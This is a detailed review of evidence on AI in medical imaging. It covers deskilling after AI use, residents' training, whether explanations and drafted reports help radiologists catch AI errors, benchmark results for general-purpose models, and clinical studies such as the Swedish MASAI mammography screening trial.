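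Two other measures in the study, adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats as evidence against a real loss of skill. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same relative drop as in the main result, and the change narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could easily have missed a drop of that size.

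A newer trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
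|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors probably kept little or none of their gain, even though their average rate was higher in the last phase than in the first. The three who started with the lowest rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Once the researchers accounted for who had done each procedure, the difference between the two phases almost disappeared.

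Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors, who gained well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors who did some of their colonoscopies without AI. In those procedures, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who had started with low rates stayed about the same. This is also evidence against deskilling, but the second group, who had more room to improve, don't seem to have learned much.

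Radiologists have good reason to test for deskilling after the Polish colonoscopy result, but they can't use it to estimate how much to expect. Colonoscopy and radiology both involve searching for small abnormalities while software marks possible ones. But a doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer a camera and decide on the spot how long to look, whereas a radiologist can go back over a stored image. The Polish doctors were also experienced, so their results are weak evidence about residents who are still learning the skill.

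The Polish doctors seem more likely to have made less effort than to have lost ability, since three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Sánchez calls the finding an early signal, and it doesn't show that the decline is lasting or occurs in other specialties.

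### Changing how residents train

Pesapane, like Wu, wants residents to read the images before they see the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The eight residents in the chest X-ray experiment used the software this way and were no better afterwards than those without it. But the experiment didn't test whether residents learn more by reading first than by seeing the AI's marks from the start, which teachers also need to know. In Pesapane's experiment in Milan, reading first barely reduced how often radiologists accepted a wrong grade.

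Another proposal is regular practice without AI, which experts called for after the Polish study, according to The Decoder. No trial described here has tested this as training. The Polish doctors already did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. If AI caused the decline, working without AI on alternate days was not enough to prevent it.

A teacher could still use AI-free sessions to test what a resident can do alone. *AI as Teammate* argues that deskilling is relatively easy to detect, because the person used to do better, and that the remedy is in principle to bring back the lost practice. But a resident who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare with, so the teacher would need to know what residents at that stage can normally do.

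Wu also wants trainees to study cases in which the AI was wrong. Pesapane would have residents write one line whenever they reject the AI's reading or accept it over their own, so that after a year they know where the tool fails on their own patients. Neither proposal seems to have been tested, but Sánchez describes a related trial with discouraging results. In it, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem.

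Some randomised evidence supports combining AI with a human teacher. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents who studied with a chatbot and then discussed the material with a teacher got the highest exam scores, with total study time equal across groups. The exam measured only short-term results, and the chatbot was of limited help in interpreting the ultrasound images.

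Professional bodies have also begun to write guidance. Pedersen and colleagues mention a curriculum on the safe use of AI from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, whose members do colonoscopies.

### Do radiologists still need every skill?

Losing a skill isn't necessarily bad. Wu points out that when CT and MRI arrived, radiologists concentrated more on cross-sectional anatomy and less on some of the skills needed for conventional X-rays. Similarly, nobody expects pilots to do every calculation by hand. If software can reliably measure tumours, residents could spend their time on something more useful. Annemiek Snoeckx, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope, expects radiologists to become experts in supervising such systems and "knowing when the tool might be wrong".

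Wu's reply is that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. This is more convincing for some tasks than others. A radiologist can check a tumour measurement by looking at where the software has drawn the line, which takes much less skill than finding the tumour. But to notice that the software has missed a nodule, the radiologist has to search the lung and find it. So as long as radiologists are expected to catch the AI's misses, they need to keep their ability to search.

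Knowing the task is not enough, though, since the AI's misses misled even the experienced breast screening readers in Nottingham.

The argument for keeping these skills would be weaker if AI became so accurate that radiologists' checks rarely improved on it. Even then, some radiologists would need to read without AI because, as Wu notes, some hospitals will have little or none.

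## Do explanations and drafted reports help radiologists catch the AI's errors?

In two recent experiments, the more convincing an AI's explanations were, the more willing doctors were to accept its advice, even when it was wrong. Developers often add explanations in the hope that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI can see what its answer is based on and reject it if it is wrong. Errors are even harder to catch when software writes the whole report.

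### What an explanation lets a radiologist check

Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, point out that a doctor can follow a simple model, such as a decision tree, from input to output. Most image-reading software is too complex for that, so it needs a separate technique to explain its results afterwards, and that technique can only approximate what influenced them.

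A box or heat map lets the radiologist check what the AI has marked, but not what it has missed. A heat map can also show that the AI is right for the wrong reason, for example if the bright area covers a label in the corner of the X-ray instead of the lung. But in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check every detection to decide which ones are false.

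Some systems show a similar past case next to the patient's image. The radiologist can then check whether the two really look alike. This helps if they have found an abnormality and don't know what it is, but not if they can't find it.

Radiologists can only judge an AI's confidence figures over many cases, by seeing whether it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. They can't check a single figure against the image. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tests how well confidence matches accuracy in a model that drafts reports and rates its own confidence on a scale up to 10. Reports rated 6 or more scored 0.43 on average for factual accuracy, and those rated 10 scored 0.45, so the rating barely distinguished more accurate reports from less accurate ones. After the researchers trained the model to match its ratings more closely to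 its accuracy, the averages were 0.47 and 0.64. But the retrained model gave its top rating to only 53 reports, compared with 1,379 before.

A written rationale lists the findings that supposedly support a diagnosis, so the radiologist can compare each one with the image. But a language model can write a plausible rationale that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and it may not even have used the image much. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) classes the general-purpose models Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL as using the X-ray and Mistral Small 4 as unstable. Mistral's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, was 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

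### Boxes and typical examples

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 US doctors. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents.

Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays. For each one, they read a short note on the patient, opened the X-ray, and then saw a suggested diagnosis from "ChestAId", which the researchers described as an AI about as good as an expert. Radiologists had prepared the suggestions. Each doctor saw six correct suggestions and two wrong ones.

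Some doctors saw a local explanation, which was a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The others saw a global explanation, which was a typical example of the suggested disease, supposedly from the AI's training images.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
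| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made doctors more accurate when the advice was right. Two of the largest gains were for a rib fracture, where accuracy rose from 46% to 64%, and a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), where it rose from 80% to 97%. A rib fracture is easy to overlook, which may explain why a box helped.

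When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. We can't tell how many of these errors the advice caused, because no group diagnosed the X-rays without it. No group got advice without an explanation either, so the experiment doesn't show whether a typical example is better than no explanation.

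Doctors also agreed with the AI's advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues measured this as how closely the final diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the time the doctor spent considering it. They call quick agreement "simple trust", which roughly means "reliance without verification".

Speed alone is weak evidence that doctors weren't checking the AI's advice. Looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two whole X-rays, so a careful doctor would also be quicker with the box. It's more worrying that the doctors spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, since someone who was checking properly would probably have taken longer when it was wrong.

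Boxes could still be worth having even if they increase over-reliance. In this experiment, they raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, though the second difference may not be real. At those rates, boxes improve accuracy on average as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time, even though they don't help doctors catch its errors.

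The researchers also displayed a confidence figure between 65% and 94%, chosen at random and therefore unrelated to whether the advice was right. The figure still changed how well the explanations worked. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with a box than with a typical example only if the figure was low, while the other doctors did so only if it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists are especially swayed by a box with high confidence, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of a typical example with low confidence.

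The doctors may not have noticed any of this, since the type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt in their own diagnosis.

### Good arguments for a wrong diagnosis

Song and colleagues (2026) studied written rationales with 10 readers and 100 chest cases, which included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET (a scan that shows how active tissue is). They compared two kinds of help, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. GPT-5 received the patient's clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and 76% of its diagnoses were correct. The older GPT-4o received the same clinical details, but the images themselves instead of a description, and only 27% of its diagnoses were correct.

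AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the radiologists' descriptions. They may explain part of it, but the model changed too, so we can't tell how much. As in the brain MRI study, a model that works from a radiologist's description also can't make up for what the radiologist left out.

The researchers scored the quality of each rationale. When the rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). At an odds ratio of 1.71, a reader who would otherwise accept half of the incorrect suggestions would accept 63% of them.

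In one case, a lump in a 50-year-old woman's chest wall was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and supported this with a detailed description of a nodule on the CT scan. The explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

The other patient was a 61-year-old man with diabetes, a cough and shortness of breath. Three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and its rationale scored 5 out of 5. All five readers then gave the right diagnosis. Both rationales were detailed and well argued, so a reader couldn't have used those qualities to decide which one to believe.

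More expert readers were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54. With more expertise, the reader in the example above would accept 35% of incorrect suggestions instead of 50%. Song and colleagues say that expertise helps doctors recognise reasoning that is persuasive but unsound. This is consistent with the Turkish experiment with written breast cases, in which the advanced residents rejected most misleading risk figures.

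The link between good rationales and errors may not be entirely causal, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad rationales at random. It's easier to write a convincing rationale for a plausible diagnosis than for an absurd one, and readers would be more likely to accept the plausible one anyway. Similarly, readers used the advice better when the model was more confident, but this could be because its confident suggestions were more often correct.

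### Checking a draft

Suppose an AI drafts a chest X-ray report that says there is a little fluid at the base of the left lung and no nodules. The radiologist can check the first statement by looking at one spot, but to check the second they have to search both lungs, as they would have done without the AI. If the draft doesn't mention nodules, nothing in it reminds the radiologist to look for them.

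A drafted report can save radiologists time writing, which is harmless. But they may also spend less time searching the images, and then they are less likely to find what the draft left out.

Omissions can be common. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of outpatient imaging centres, tested a model that drafts chest X-ray reports and found that its sensitivity for lung nodules was 62.6%. Further training on more than 150,000 of the company's own examinations raised its sensitivity to 80.8%, so it still missed about one nodule in five. Its specificity dropped modestly.

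*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) separated the time saved on writing from the effect of the AI. The researchers tracked the eye movements of eight readers in Aachen, Germany. Four were novices (two medical students and two residents early in their training), and four were residents who had reported an average of about 4,500 chest X-rays each.

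The readers reported on the same 35 X-rays from intensive care in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. They wrote free text in one session and filled in a template with a fixed list of findings in another. In a third session, an AI had already filled in the template, and they could change its entries. The researchers warned them that the AI was still in development and might make mistakes.

| | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
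|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Eye movements across the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Time looking at the report | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The experts were six radiologists, whose majority vote was the reference standard.

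The template alone, without AI, accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. The AI mainly improved accuracy, especially for the novices. The more experienced residents were about as accurate in all three sessions.

The AI made no statistically significant difference to how the readers looked at the X-ray, compared with the template alone. But their eye movements across the X-ray fell by about a fifth, and eight readers are too few to rule out a real effect. If the effect is real, the readers searched less with the AI, as the Dutch radiologists did when reading mammograms.

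The AI alone agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.81, higher than any reader in any session. Khoobi and colleagues take the drop from 0.81 to 0.71 as a sign that the readers engaged critically with the draft. They probably did, but on balance their corrections made the reports worse, since signing every draft unchanged would have brought them closer to the experts.

The AI's score may overstate its ability, because it was trained on X-rays and reports from the same hospital and could have picked up that hospital's habits in grading the severity of findings. Still, the result suggests that radiologists in training can review a draft critically without being good at finding its errors.

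### Drafts at scale

AI drafting of radiology reports is already widespread in at least one large American group of practices, though it is officially research. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, the company's models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026. Radiologists at practices affiliated with Radiology Partners review, edit and sign the drafts.

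Another company, Aidoc, has published the most relevant results on accuracy. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) carries Aidoc's announcement of a study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Radiologists read some of them with First Read, Aidoc's drafting software, and others without it. Specialists who didn't know which reports had been drafted with First Read then reviewed them all on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system in which radiologists rate how far they agree with a colleague's report.

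| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports the reviewers agreed with | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| X-ray reports the reviewers agreed with | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| X-ray reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

If the software caused the difference, it prevented about 20 significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans, which would be a large benefit. But Aidoc itself calls the study preliminary. In its summary, the company describes the reviewers as independent but doesn't say who ran the study, who paid for it, or how the researchers decided which examinations to read with First Read. If those examinations were easier, or if better radiologists read them, they would have had fewer discrepancies even without the software.

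Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't tell us whether radiologists catch the drafts' errors. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 40 important findings in 1,000 scans. With drafts, they might miss only 10 of those but let through 10 new errors from the drafts. Total errors would fall from 40 to 20, even though the radiologists may have caught hardly any of the drafts' mistakes. To measure how many they catch, researchers would have to compare the draft, the signed report and the right answer for each patient.

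Mosaic Clinical Technologies' own evaluation has the same gap. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes an internal study of 237,905 examinations that radiologists had originally read without AI. Expert panels reviewed a sample in which the AI's draft, the original report or both contained a finding, without knowing the source of each finding. The company says the drafts would have increased detection by about 40% on average across 50 conditions, and that significant errors were no more common in the drafts than in the original reports.

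That figure measures what the AI would add to a radiologist's report. When a radiologist checks a draft, the findings it omits matter most. The panels also couldn't catch anything that both the radiologist and the AI had missed.

Neither company's drafting software has FDA authorisation. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that First Read had received a Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays, which is meant to speed up access to promising devices. In the same announcement, Aidoc named automation bias as a known risk of such software and noted that every sentence in a report carries legal weight.

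### How good are general-purpose models?

Anyone can also upload a scan to a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini and ask for a diagnosis. These models have improved quickly on hard radiology cases. In September 2025, CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, released a test called Radiology's Last Exam. The best model got about 30% of the cases right, while qualified radiologists got 83%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Google's new model got 51%, ahead of the trainees' 45%.

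The newest version of the test has 200 cases and also measures whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives results for 16 models, including several from mid-2026. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and nearly matched the human experts.

The main score depends on confidence too. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A model that is fully confident in every diagnosis and gets 100 right and 100 wrong would score 0. If it had answered "I don't know" for 60 of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 600.

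On this measure, the human experts scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. So the remaining gap is largely in identifying which diagnoses to doubt, which is also what a radiologist would need the AI's confidence figure for.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on the test. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a study of 95 quiz cases from a 2024 radiology conference, in which OpenAI's o1 was about as accurate as expert radiologists. But its successor, o3, was among the models that scored below the trainees on Radiology's Last Exam in 2025. Both tests use cases picked to be interesting or difficult, so neither measures how often a model would be wrong in a normal day's work, where most scans show nothing unusual.

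Medical training did not make the models more cautious. On the newest test, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models built specifically for medicine tried to diagnose almost every case, and they were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

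## What has happened when AI was used on real patients?

Hospitals have used detection software since the late 1990s, with mixed results. The first generation of mammography software didn't make radiologists more accurate. A modern system for detecting blood clots had no visible effect on how many clots radiologists diagnosed. But in a large Swedish trial, screening with AI found more breast cancers while radiologists did far fewer readings.

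### The first generation of mammography software

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. By 2002 clinics could charge Medicare for using it, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

In the reader study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms with and without the software. All the mammograms had originally passed as normal, but 31 of the women had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screening rounds. With the software's marks, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without them. But they also called back healthy women more often, in 23.9% of readings compared with 16.9%.

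The software put at least one mark on 82% of the cases without cancer, so in ordinary screening a radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of its marks.

Studies of routine use did not find that the software made radiologists more accurate. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied American community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used the software. A follow-up study in 2011 found that radiologists using it called back more healthy women without detecting more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015) looked at digital mammograms from later years and still found no improvement in accuracy.

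Most clinics already had the software by the time this evidence came in. As late as 2008, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that the software would become increasingly important, though they acknowledged the debate about whether it worked in practice.

### A clot detector in eight hospitals

The embolism software that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied went live at eight sites of one American health system between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers collected 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, with reports signed by 389 radiologists. They had the AI's result for 53,880 of them.

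On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily. But the gap may have little to do with trust, as the results per 10,000 scans show:

| | AI flagged a clot | AI flagged nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot | 892 | 157 | 1,049 |
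| Radiologist diagnosed no clot | 174 | 8,777 | 8,951 |
| Total | 1,066 | 8,934 | 10,000 |

In this table, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 98% of its negative results. (The 97% is an average of the radiologists' individual rates, which counts a radiologist with a handful of scans as much as one with a thousand.) The pattern is the same when we measure how often the AI agreed with the radiologists, although the software produced its results without seeing their reports. It flagged 85% of the scans in which they diagnosed a clot and flagged nothing in 98% of those they considered clear. Most scans show no clot, so any two competent readers will agree on most of the normal ones.

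### Learning or automation bias?

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They overruled 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may also have developed automation bias and stopped checking the flags properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention a third possibility, that hospitals' fear of missed diagnoses and lawsuits encourages radiologists to go along with the AI. The software's display also improved over the years, which may have made correct flags easier to confirm.

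The rejection rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Imagine 100 flags, of which 85 mark real clots and 15 are false alarms, and radiologists who at first reject all 15 false alarms and 15 of the real clots:

| | Flags rejected | Real clots rejected | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Later, if radiologists have learned which flags are right | 12 | 0 | 3 |
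| Later, if they just defer more to every flag | 12 | 6 | 9 |

In both versions, the rejection rate falls from 30% to 12%. But if the radiologists have learned, their errors fall from 15 to 3. If they just defer more, they still make 15 errors, and 9 patients without a clot may now get blood thinners they don't need.

To find out which version is more accurate, researchers would need an independent reference standard, such as a panel of specialists who reread a sample of the flagged scans. This study had no such standard and only compared the AI's result with the radiologist's report, so both could have been wrong when they agreed.

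The overall diagnosis rate doesn't clearly show whether the AI helped radiologists find more clots, either. They diagnosed a clot in 10.11% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.25% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. They may have found no additional clots, or they may have found some while clots became less common among the patients they scanned.

### What the follow-up scans can tell us

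Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also checked what happened when a patient had a second scan within 30 days. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had a second scan in that time.

When the AI had flagged a clot on the first scan but the radiologist had rejected the flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 65.4% of cases and both found one in 30.8%. These percentages suggest there were only about 26 such patients, so 30.8% is 8 people. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 54.2% of cases, or roughly 26 of 48 patients.

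The second scans are only weak evidence that radiologists were usually right to reject the AI's flags and often wrong to overrule its negative results, because blood clots can form or dissolve within a month, especially if the patient has started treatment. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on the second in only 36.1% of cases.

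The patients who came back for a second scan were also unusual, because doctors order one for a reason, such as worsening symptoms. The other 96.2% of patients had no second scan to compare.

### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's flags even after five years, while others accepted nearly all of them. Among the 5% who disagreed most, the rejection rate started at around 65%, fell to 30% by the second year and then rose to about 50%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much at first and later returned to their own judgement.

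Some of this variation is probably noise. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about one scan in nine, so they would see roughly seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting a flag, about one radiologist in eleven would still reject three or more out of seven by chance.

Experience didn't clearly predict how often radiologists accepted the flags. Those who had left medical school more than 20 years earlier agreed with 80.6% of flags, and those who had left 6 to 10 years earlier agreed with 87.2%, but the differences between experience groups could be due to chance. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons, and each radiologist counted equally even though a quarter of them had typically read only seven scans in total.

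The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's preview image. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with about 81% of flags. The radiologists who rarely viewed the preview may have ignored the AI, while those who viewed it most often may have looked closely and found reasons to disagree. But radiologists might also look more closely at a flag because they already doubt it.

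### No faster, and no clear effect on deaths

The software was supposed to speed up urgent diagnoses by moving flagged scans to the top of the queue. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours afterwards. For patients with a clot, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours.

The alerts usually came too late to change the order in which radiologists read scans. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. When an alert did come first, it was typically by 8.8 minutes. So the triage tool mostly served as a second opinion on scans that radiologists were already reading.

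Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues are more positive about efficiency. They suggest that the AI may have improved the workflow, because each radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month with it, up from 5.3, and the time to diagnosis barely changed. But the health system was also ordering far more scans and had fewer radiologists signing the reports, so the monthly figure could have risen without the AI.

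The paper also describes mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true for deaths within a year (11.71% before the AI and 11.84% after). But deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, an increase too large to be chance. This doesn't mean that the AI harmed anyone, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the patients may have been sicker. About nine in ten scans showed no clot, so even a perfect clot detector could have prevented only some of the deaths. For the same reasons, stable mortality wouldn't have proved that the AI was safe.

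The study describes how radiologists behaved with the AI, but it doesn't yet show whether the AI made them better at diagnosing clots. The hospitals introduced the software at different times, and the researchers plan to use the differences in timing to estimate its effects.

### Aneurysms in shadow mode

In a study at Northwell Health, a large American health system, Aidoc's software looked for aneurysms in 3,856 CT brain scans while radiologists read them as usual. The software ran in "shadow mode", so the radiologists never saw its results (Russo, *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*). When the software and the radiologists disagreed, specialists in brain imaging decided which was right.

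| | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of aneurysms found | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| Share of positive findings that were right | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| Aneurysms that only this reader found | 55 | 30 |

These figures imply about 195 aneurysms, of which the radiologists found 140 and the AI found 165. Adding the 55 that only the AI found would have raised the radiologists' total by 39%, the headline result in Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026).

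The 39% is a calculation of what could have happened, because no radiologist used the AI. To get the full gain, radiologists would have had to accept all 55 of the AI's real finds and keep finding the 30 aneurysms it missed. Mammography readers in Nottingham found fewer of the AI's misses when they could see its output. If the radiologists wrongly rejected 10 of the real finds and overlooked 10 of the AI's misses, the gain would fall from 39% to 25%. The AI also raised 46 false alarms that weren't in the radiologists' reports, and radiologists would have had to reject all of them to avoid adding any false alarms of their own.

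The specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so these figures leave out any aneurysm that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Both probably found a smaller share of the aneurysms than the table suggests.

At Northwell, the software was more useful for inpatients than for outpatients. Among inpatients, it found 18 additional aneurysms and raised only 7 false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only 4 additional aneurysms and raised more false alarms than that. Russo points out that a hospital could use shadow mode to check for such differences before it lets the software influence any reports.

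### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can improve care in practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI.

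In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Giving every woman one reader instead of two would have cut readings by 50%, so about one woman in eight probably still had two. Even with fewer readings, radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group.

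Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which it defined as cancers that appeared before the next screening or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive.

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
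| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why 12% fewer interval cancers isn't proof

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with AI is not much worse than standard screening. This is easier than showing that it is better. The design makes sense because AI saves so much work that many health systems would adopt it even if it only matched standard screening.

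Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as "much worse". The MASAI team set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The top of that range is below the 20% limit, so the AI passed the test.

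To show that AI reduces interval cancers, the whole confidence interval would have to be below 1. The difference between the groups was only 11 women, and with counts of this size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. So when Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, writes that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, he makes the result sound more certain than it is. (His headline says the opposite, because AI found more cancers at screening and not more interval cancers.)

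The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89 in the comparison group), large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't settle the matter either. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Even at the most optimistic end of the confidence interval, it would have had about 33 fewer. So without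 AI, most of the additional cancers would probably have stayed hidden at least until the next screening.

Finding the additional cancers early may still be good. Lund University reports that they were mostly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and women with those cancers get treatment they don't need. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round. If the AI mainly found cancers sooner, that round should have fewer cancers left to find.

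### A test of the whole workflow

We can't tell from MASAI how the AI's marks affected the radiologists, because the two groups differed in several ways at once. The AI group had risk scores and marks on the image, and usually one reader instead of two. The marks might have helped a lot, or they might have done nothing while the risk scores directed second readings to the women who most needed them.

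Lång's team is trying to separate these effects by running the same AI on the standard group's mammograms, which radiologists read without seeing the AI's output. The team can then compare how radiologists with and without AI read mammograms with similar AI scores. They want to know whether AI reduces false alarms among low-risk mammograms and missed cancers among high-risk ones.

A health service deciding whether to adopt the system may need to know only the result for the whole workflow. But that result might not carry over to a clinic that uses just part of the workflow. In American clinics, for example, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save.

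### Germany and Hungary

PRAIM, a German study, tested AI in screening on an even larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports on 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom were screened with AI and the rest without it. Both groups had double reading.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
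| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back | 37.4 | 38.3 |

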